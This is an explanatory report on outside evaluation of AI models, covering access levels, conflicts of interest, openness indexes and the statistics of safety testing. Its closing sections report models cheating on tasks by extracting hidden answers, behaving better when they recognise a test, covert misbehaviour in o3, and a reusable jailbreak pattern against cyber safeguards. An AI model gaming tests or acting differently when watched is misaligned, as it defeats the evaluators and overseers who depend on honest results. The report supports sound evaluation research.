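# Independent evaluation of AI models: access, conflicts of interest and participation in setting standards

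## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and what do they depend on?

In an independent evaluation, people or organisations outside an AI developer assess its model or the safety practices around it. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and holds its weights, data, code and test records. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside evaluators, also called third-party evaluators, might test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it deceives its users, or whether the developer keeps its published safety promises. Customers, insurers, investors and governments want this information, but few of them could get it alone.

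Developers also test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence complained at a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that launch dates put pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Outsiders can help even when developers test carefully, because a close-knit team tends to share blind spots. British and American government testers have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

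The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which seems to let the company decide whether to use them.

### What the developer holds

Anyone with an account can type questions into a commercial model and read what comes back. An evaluator who can send inputs and read outputs, and do nothing more, has black-box access. White-box access means being able to inspect or alter a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which determine how the model responds) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Intermediate levels exist, but at the start of 2026 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, as Brundage and colleagues found. Their inventory of what a company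 could show an auditor runs to several dozen items, of which these are the main ones:

| What the developer holds | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Weights and activations | What happens inside the model when it answers |
| Training data | What the model learned from, and whether it had already seen the test questions |
| Code and design documents | How the company trained the model and built the product around it |
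| Checkpoints (saved versions from points in training) | When an ability or a bad habit appeared |
| Versions with few safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse |
| Internal test results, with prompts, scoring rules and logs | Which tests the company ran, how it ran them and what it left out of the system card |
| Monitoring records and incident reports | How the model fails, and how people misuse it, in real use |
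| Minutes, decision logs and staff | Who decided that the model was safe enough, and how the company uses it internally |

The last row matters because a company may keep a powerful model for its own staff, and evaluators who test only the public product then learn nothing about it. Documents have limits too. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor who receives a million documents gets no more done than one who receives none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

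California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on the most capable models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), describes the same gap from a legislator's perspective. It found that the public lacks information on how companies acquire data, handle safety and security, and test models before release, and on what effects the models have afterwards.

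The companies that hold the information about a model also have a large say in its evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. Many people who make this complaint, including Chowdhury, work for evaluation organisations and would gain from wider access. But Anthropic, itself a developer, concedes part of the point in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), acknowledging that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report their findings.

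### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of evaluators' independence from the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the system, and in second-party evaluation, the developer contracts someone else to do so. Third-party evaluation, in this strict sense, is done by people with no such contract. According to the proposal, it has four advantages: far more people can take part, they bring expertise and points of view the company lacks, they have no conflict of interest, and they can react quickly when a problem surfaces.

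Most writers and companies use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, for any outside body, whether or not the developer pays it. The difference matters for a case like Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic engaged in September 2026. Anthropic describes the arrangement as independent evaluation, but it will also pay for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), so Accenture is a second party under the stricter scheme. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

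Some evaluators fit neither category. An organisation may refuse a developer's money but still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and free use of its computers to run the tests. The developer is not a client, but it could withdraw both.

### Who the evaluators are

Non-profits do much of the best-known outside evaluation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use model access and a significant amount of free computing from AI companies.

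Apollo Research, another non-profit, is known for testing whether models scheme against their users or developers. Transluce, a third, reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on whom they take the user to be, and tended to answer more cautiously when they took the user to be on the staff of an AI company. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but they can complicate testing a model that may recognise its testers.

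Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most evaluators get. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten members of the network, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, and offers guidance to third-party evaluators. State institutes do not need developers' money, but they have still depended on developers choosing to take part. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to match the pace of the industry.

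Academics mostly have the same access to models as any customer, which makes it easy to produce many evaluations but limits their depth. The distinction between university and company evaluators is also not always clear. For example, researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research jointly built a medical evaluation based on knowledge of herbal remedies from ten African countries.

Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work at Anthropic, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure software.

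SAfriSenti, a South African benchmarking project, used university hardware and rented cloud machines, had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label its data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) rates it among the two most independent of twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa, but the project's dependence on volunteers limits how far it can grow.

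### How open, and how safe

People ask outside evaluators two questions that are easily confused. One is how open a model is, meaning what the developer has released and on what terms others may use it. The other is how safe it is, which covers what it can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) treats datasets, code and weights as separate components of a model, and a developer can publish one while keeping the others private. Anybody can download and copy the weights of an open-weight model. This gives outsiders a form of white-box access, but it does not let them see the training data, internal test results or monitoring records. An evaluator can largely determine how open a model is by reading its licence and checking which components can be downloaded.

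AI safety requires testing. A test that draws out dangerous behaviour shows that the model is capable of it, but a test may also find none because it was too weak. The worst behaviour an evaluator finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Outside evaluators can depend on a developer for information even when the model's weights are published. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment, which looked especially at whether further training could raise the model's dangerous capabilities. The reviewers drew partly on unpublished drafts of that assessment, which they could not have got from the weights.

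### What evaluators measure against

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or methods for others to follow, such as what a product must do or how to test it. The US standards agency NIST, for example, has proposed a first draft of a standard on testing and evaluating AI. It would help people choose suitable tests for a given system but would not prescribe the tests, because the methods are still changing too fast. NIST would then give the draft to the international standards bodies, where it expects to have no more influence than any ordinary contributor.

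Laws and official codes can also call for independent assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also specifies when an independent assessment is required, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes.

The rules an evaluator checks against affect which risks it looks for. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that different rules cover. The Code of Practice fully includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly includes social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave out those social harms. So an evaluator hired to check compliance with the California law has no reason to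 look for emotional dependence, even if it is common.

Adan and colleagues call the power to set such terms "framework authority". Those who hold it decide what counts as harm, which measurements to use and how to analyse the results. Adan and colleagues distinguish this from contributing material within a framework that others have set. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but other institutes had set the harm categories and the scoring.

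Outside evaluators often have no agreed standard to measure against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying" when the risk is losing control of AI. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about that risk, so outsiders have little they can clearly confirm or refute. Cotra writes in her own name but is on the technical staff of METR, which might be expected to prefer the opposite conclusion.

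### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Many assessment organisations are small, and one that depends on fees from the company it assesses has an obvious financial reason to keep that company happy. Personal ties also count. In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi reported METR's reply that he joined the board after the investigation had ended. Readers have good reason to want to know about the marriage, but it is not evidence that any finding was wrong, which someone could establish only by checking the findings.

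Independence requires more than the absence of such ties. Adan and colleagues break it into several parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others. Evaluators need to choose their own methods, and to interpret and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They also need the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep working when the next model arrives.

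In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The work had consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to reveal what it found. By contrast, researchers from the African research community Masakhane designed and published their own benchmark, Uhura. But they reached the models through commercial interfaces, partly on free credits from OpenAI, and nothing on record guarantees that they could do so again.

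Across the twelve projects, control over design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

Their coding also rests on a disputed judgement about money. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treat a company's free credits as only partly the evaluator's own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, is more suspicious of donors. He objects that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, share staff, board members and funding from effective altruism. This philanthropic movement is much concerned with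 catastrophic risks from AI. Such donors have no product to protect, but their priorities may still affect which risks evaluators study.

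## How can outsiders tell how open a model is?

To check how open a model is, an outsider has to decide which components should be available, then find each one or confirm that it is missing. When volunteers tried this on 13 AI systems in 2024, most of the volunteers got stuck looking for the documents.

### What a developer can release

Anyone with a model's weights, suitable hardware and inference code, the program that loads the weights and produces answers, can run the model and adapt it. Training code shows how the developer produced the weights. The developer can publish the training data in full, describe it, or say nothing about it. Documentation usually includes a model card, which is a short account of the model's purpose, test results and risks. It sometimes also includes a data card, which gives similar information about a dataset.

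Each component also needs a licence, and the right kind depends on the component. The usual open-source licences are meant for software, whereas weights are data. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) recommends open-data licences for weights and calls the common practice of using software licences an untested legal grey area. It also cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves users without clear permission to do anything with them.

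Meta introduced Llama 2 in 2023 as an open-source model. It released the weights and the architecture (the design of the network) under its own licence, which restricts how people may use the model, and did not release the training data. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), neither the European Union nor the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, recognises Llama 2 as open source. Critics call this kind of marketing "open-washing". *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) surveyed 46 systems that claimed some openness and concluded that many were, at best, open only in their weights.

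### Two ways to draw the line

The Open Source Initiative published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (OSAID) in October 2024, after a public drafting process. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data, all on terms that preserve those freedoms.

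The data requirement is the contentious one. The developer must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others could obtain from third parties, and give the source of each. But it does not have to release the dataset itself. Some critics told the Open Source Initiative that nobody can properly understand or reproduce a model without its original data, and that a definition of open source should require its release.

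The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has several levels where OSAID has a single threshold. White and colleagues, who designed it, use "openness" for the licence on a component and "completeness" for how many components the developer has released. They identify 17 components, a few of them optional, and sort models into three classes:

| Class | What the developer must release | What an outsider can then do |
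|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card, data card | Run, adapt and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting software | Repeat the developer's tests and find faults in the code |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints | Follow the model's development and, in principle, reproduce it |

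A model drops to a lower class if even one component is missing or wrongly licensed, and it gets no class at all if that component belongs to Class III. Class I, the highest class, makes an exception for training datasets and accepts them under any licence or none, presumably because developers seldom own the text they train on.

OSAID and the framework overlap, but their requirements differ. OSAID requires developers to publish their training code, which Class III does not, but lets them withhold the datasets that Class I requires. Other bodies use different criteria. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, for example, adds conditions about ethical uses, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). A literature review cited in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) counted 98 distinct concepts of openness across different fields. *Europe and Open Source AI*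 (August 2026) still called the definition of open-source AI "unsettled".

### Thirteen systems and their paperwork

Most of the checking took place in May 2024, while OSAID was still in draft. Volunteers signed up to review 13 systems that their developers described as open, using versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8 of the definition. They looked for documents showing that each required component was available and that people could legally study, use, modify and share it. The components came from an early version of the Linux Foundation's framework and included the architecture, the weights, the code for preparing data and for training, testing and running the model, and any supporting software. The reviewers' spreadsheets were public.

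Most volunteers could not complete their reviews or reach a conclusion, the Open Source Initiative reports, because they had trouble finding the necessary documents online. It nevertheless published these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), Starcoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) |
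| Lacked required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |
| No published result | Arctic, OpenCV, Viking |

Starcoder2 is a puzzle, since it was not among the 13 and has no listed reviewer. (LLM360's two models counted as one system.)

Some of these verdicts are more certain than others. Those on the middle group are easy to confirm because licences are public. But to fail a system for a missing component, the reviewers had to be sure they had not overlooked it. An oversight is unlikely for Llama 2, because two of its four reviewers worked at Meta and could presumably have pointed to anything the others had missed. Grok's two reviewers had no listed connection to xAI.

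The exercise also tested the definition itself. The Open Source Initiative wanted to know whether a definition that did not require training datasets would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama, and it did. Because the organisation had decided beforehand which systems it hoped would pass and which would fail, the result shows that the definition works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the definition draws the line in the right place.

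The reviewers' affiliations matter too. Of the five models that passed, only OLMo and T5 had no reviewer from their own developer. Two Google employees checked OLMo, and a researcher at the University of Tartu checked Google's T5. Three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, which built it, and the only reviewer for LLM360's models worked at LLM360. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that LLM360 was "self-certified".

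### The checklist and the people who can fill it in

The Open Source Initiative therefore decided to keep certifying licences, as it does for software, and not to certify individual AI systems by itself. Anyone who wanted to certify a system would need its creators to cooperate, because they are best placed to identify its components and say which legal terms apply.

They also gain good publicity and legal advantages if a model passes. The February 2024 text of the AI Act, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined, excused developers of models under a free and open licence from drawing up detailed technical documentation, though they would still have to publish a summary of the training content. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried that a company could claim the benefits of being open source by putting an approved licence on its weights, which reveal very little on their own. The European Open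 Source AI Index, which the two researchers run at Radboud University in the Netherlands, points out that the Act treats open systems differently but does not define openness. Developers may also gain funding, since *Europe and Open Source AI* recommends that the EU make OSAID the minimum condition for funding and reward developers who reach the Linux Foundation's higher classes.

The Model Openness Framework has the same weakness by design. The developer lists its components and licences in an online tool, claims a class and receives a badge to display. No central authority checks the claim. White and colleagues rely on developers' honesty, on the public to file disputes, and on the damage a false claim would do to a developer's reputation. This probably works well enough for missing files, which anyone can notice, but it works less well when a developer has quietly left something out of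 a dataset.

Much of the dilemma would go away if the developer supplied a link and a licence for every component, and somebody with no stake in the result opened the links and judged the model. The failure of Llama 2 suggests that a developer's involvement does not have to corrupt the outcome. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues for a compliance process that covers individual systems as well as licences, a task the Open Source Initiative decided it could not take on alone.

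### Scoring what companies tell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, measures each year how much the companies behind large general-purpose models tell the public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the company's oversight of it. Only one indicator is about open weights, so a company can do well with a closed model. For example, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, kept its weights closed and scored 72.

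The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, down from 14 in 2024. The team used public information to compile reports on six more that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could add or correct information, after which the average score rose by almost ten points.

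IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, came third with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The companies disclosed least about data and computing power. Eight of the 13 earned none of the five points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and the languages in it.

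The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Changes in method make this fall an unreliable measure of growing secrecy. The team made many indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. It also gathered all the information itself in 2023, whereas companies submitted it in 2024 and the work was split in 2025. The published scores average about 54 for the seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports and about 25 for the other six. Wan and colleagues say this is likely because companies that take part reveal things no outsider could have found, and because companies that decline tend to be more secretive anyway.

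Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. A year later, neither company disclosed the same information for its newer model. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to improve in the next edition, because the AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

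### Scoring what anyone can download

The European Open Source AI Index needs no cooperation from companies. Its team rates models that their providers present as open, marking each criterion as open, partial or closed. The criteria cover availability, documentation and access. There were 14 in December 2025 and 12 by April 2026, after the team dropped the two on packaged releases and programming interfaces. Each rating links to its evidence. For example, the index's entry *OLMo* links to the model's datasets, code, weights, papers and licence. Outsiders can check the ratings and send corrections.

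Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which nobody can measure on a single scale. As of late August 2026, the list of more than 120 models on their site appears to run from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university group, is first, and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, is last. Proton had advertised Lumo's code as "fully open source" (Dingemanse, 2025).

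Several models fare differently depending on who assesses them. The Open Source Initiative would not pass BLOOM because of its licence, but BLOOM is third on the European list, where the licence is one of a dozen criteria. IBM scored 95 on the American transparency index for its Granite models, but Granite is slightly below the middle of the European list. The two teams looked at different versions of Granite and also give credit for different things. IBM could earn points on the American index by describing its data, whereas the European team looks for published data or comprehensive documentation of its sources.

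The European list gives some reason to doubt LLM360's self-certified pass. Amber ranks near the top, but Crystal, apparently the same model as CrystalCoder, is near the bottom, a few places below Llama 2. The self-certification could still be right, because the European team also rates scientific papers, data sheets and the chat version of a model, none of which decided the 2024 result, and its entry for Crystal could be out of date. But someone outside LLM360 should probably recheck the pass before relying on it.

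The index's own team warns against trusting a single ranking, because the results depend on the choice of criteria. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, observes that a lawyer, a musician and a security expert each need different things from an open model. Indexes agree more on which models are most open. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own openness index in December 2025, based on developers' public information. It ranked OLMo first, though no model got full marks. OpenAI's gpt-oss had open weights and a permissive licence but very little else.

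### What "not disclosed" measures

The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), contains the scoring behind OpenAI's 35 points. Its sixth indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed data for OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI scored 0 on it because it answered "Not disclosed".

Yet the scorers' note on that indicator mentions the Associated Press as a reported source of licensed data for OpenAI. Under the first indicator, OpenAI also states that it trained the model partly on information from partnerships with third parties. The zero therefore means only that OpenAI did not name its sources, not that it licensed nothing, took data without permission or paid too little for it.

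A company can score 1 on an indicator whether or not it behaves well. One indicator covers the pay, location and protection of the people who produce training data. The index's team wrote a sample answer to guide companies, which includes workers in Kenya paid 15,000 shillings a month. A company would earn the point for reporting that wage or one ten times higher. It could even earn the point by stating that it does not know how its data workers are treated. This is reasonable in an index of transparency, but a reader who takes a high score as a sign of good conduct will be misled.

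Wan and colleagues searched for information themselves on the six companies that had not written reports, so a zero for one of these companies can also mean that nobody found the information. They also ran an AI agent, which for each company found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on between 8 and 17 of the 100 indicators. They added these finds to the reports before scoring, but the number of omissions suggests that both the searchers and the agent may have missed some published facts.

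Companies have various reasons for withholding information, some better than others. Google told the team that details of its training data could help people who want to poison it with harmful material, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic gave the same stock explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues suspect that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from talking about their data. An outsider cannot tell from a score of zero which of these reasons applies, or whether the company has something to hide.

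### Disclosures nobody can check

IBM's near-perfect score does not show that its disclosures are accurate. For example, the company stated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. The scorers judged whether the statement was specific enough to earn the point but did not inspect IBM's accounts, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such a figure very hard to estimate. There is no sign that IBM's number is wrong, but a company that made one up would have received the same point, and an honest company that kept its costs private received none.

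The best reply is that a specific public statement carries risks for a company that silence would avoid. A former employee, a journalist or a court can contradict the statement years later, and customers who relied on it may have grounds to complain. Some of the index's indicators also reward disclosures that outsiders can check. A company earns a point for publishing the code and prompts others need to repeat its tests of the model's abilities, and another for naming a financially independent body with direct access to its training data. Few companies have earned such points. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

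This answers only part of the objection, because readers still mostly have to trust what the company says about costs, wages and energy use. The total score gives points for these claims the same weight as points for claims that can be checked, so a reader with a particular question is better off looking up the individual indicators.

The European index avoids most of the problem by counting what people can open and inspect, but outsiders must still take some claims on trust. Anyone can download OLMo's training data, but an outsider would have to retrain the model to prove that the published data produced the published weights, and few organisations can afford the computing power. The intermediate checkpoints and training logs that Class I requires would at least make a false account harder to maintain.

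## What access does a safety evaluation need, and what is missed without it?

What evaluators can conclude about a model's safety depends on how deeply they can probe the model, what the developer tells them and how much time they have. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term more concrete.

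A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Safety filters are separate programs that block dangerous prompts or answers. Gradients are the signals that training uses to adjust a model's weights.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including the chain of thought; checkpoints; a version without training to refuse; a switch to turn the filters off | Which risky topics the training data includes or excludes; the developer's standing instructions to the model; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
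| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, the probability of each word the model might produce, and the filters' responses | AL1, plus the settings of the deployed product and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients and the filters themselves | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 working days |

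Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it includes a model that was never trained to refuse requests, which ordinary customers do not get.

The Code lets developers meet the "appropriate" standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They based this reading on what companies had publicly said about access, and acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a model with a big jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They think the leading companies could already provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

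An evaluator with AL1 can demonstrate dangerous abilities and find obvious weaknesses in the safeguards, but can say much less about dangers it did not find. With AL2, an evaluator can support claims about what a determined attacker could do, because fine-tuning can draw out abilities that prompting missed. An evaluator with AL3 can also look for signs that a model is concealing something, and can check the developer's reported results against the original transcripts. Even with AL3, an evaluator could not justify a general claim that a model is safe.

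### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator tests a model n times and it behaves well every time. If the runs are independent and the model fails with probability p on each, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on p is therefore about 1%. A model that fails in 1% of runs would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

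A 1% failure rate is high for a popular product, because a model with a million conversations a day would fail in 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 runs without a failure, which is hardly practical when each run is a software task lasting hours. The word probabilities in AL2 help with short answers, because the evaluator can see how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to produce one.

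The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are representative of the prompts the model will receive in use. Attackers look for a prompt that works and then reuse it, so a low failure rate on random prompts does not show that the model is safe from them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that applied the pattern automatically.

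### Short tests and weak setups

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 is the best-known case of hurried testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI had concluded that neither model reached its "High" risk threshold in any of the three areas it tracks. METR's caveat does not show that this conclusion was wrong, but it means METR's scores could not confirm it.

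Other evaluators have been rushed too. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat those that broke. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

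Evaluators also need computing power. When UK AISI raised the budget for its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising at the largest budget tested as a lower bound. It also now asks those who test its models' capabilities to run the models at least once in Codex, its coding agent, so that the tests include a setup customers are likely to use.

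METR's access has improved greatly since o3. Since GPT-5, in August 2025, it has read the reasoning of OpenAI's models in its evaluations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Anthropic also showed it an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so METR (2026) could assess the company's argument as well as its model. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and in October it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

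Better access has not always produced a usable measurement. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

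The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Although METR had far more access than in 2025, it also relied for this conclusion on OpenAI's own scores from other tests.

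### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound is also misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 270 of the 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and 30 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%. The evaluator usually cannot tell which 30 they were. If the model recognises every test, more runs will not show how it acts when it believes the situation is real.

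OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly. The model understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or not release it. It answered correctly anyway, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% in the control runs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed these signs and found the result reassuring.

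Test awareness can also change what a model does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing passages where the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model misbehaved in every condition, so an ordinary test would have detected the problem but underestimated it.

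Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal test awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. When the company suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Both analyses relied on access to the model's internals.

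Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's chain of thought and activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to fine-tuning. It also argues that if a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool unless the developer shows that those evaluators do not need it. They would not necessarily have to hold the model's weights, because the developer could run the tool on its own servers.

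The argument for parity is strong because the developer has already built the tool and judged it useful. Apollo Research goes further, saying that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Its figures do not establish that, though the assumption may be a sensible precaution with the most capable models. Apollo Research wrote the proposal with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and both have an interest in wider access. Methods for reading activations are also imperfect, and a clean result could mean that the method was designed to detect the wrong signal.

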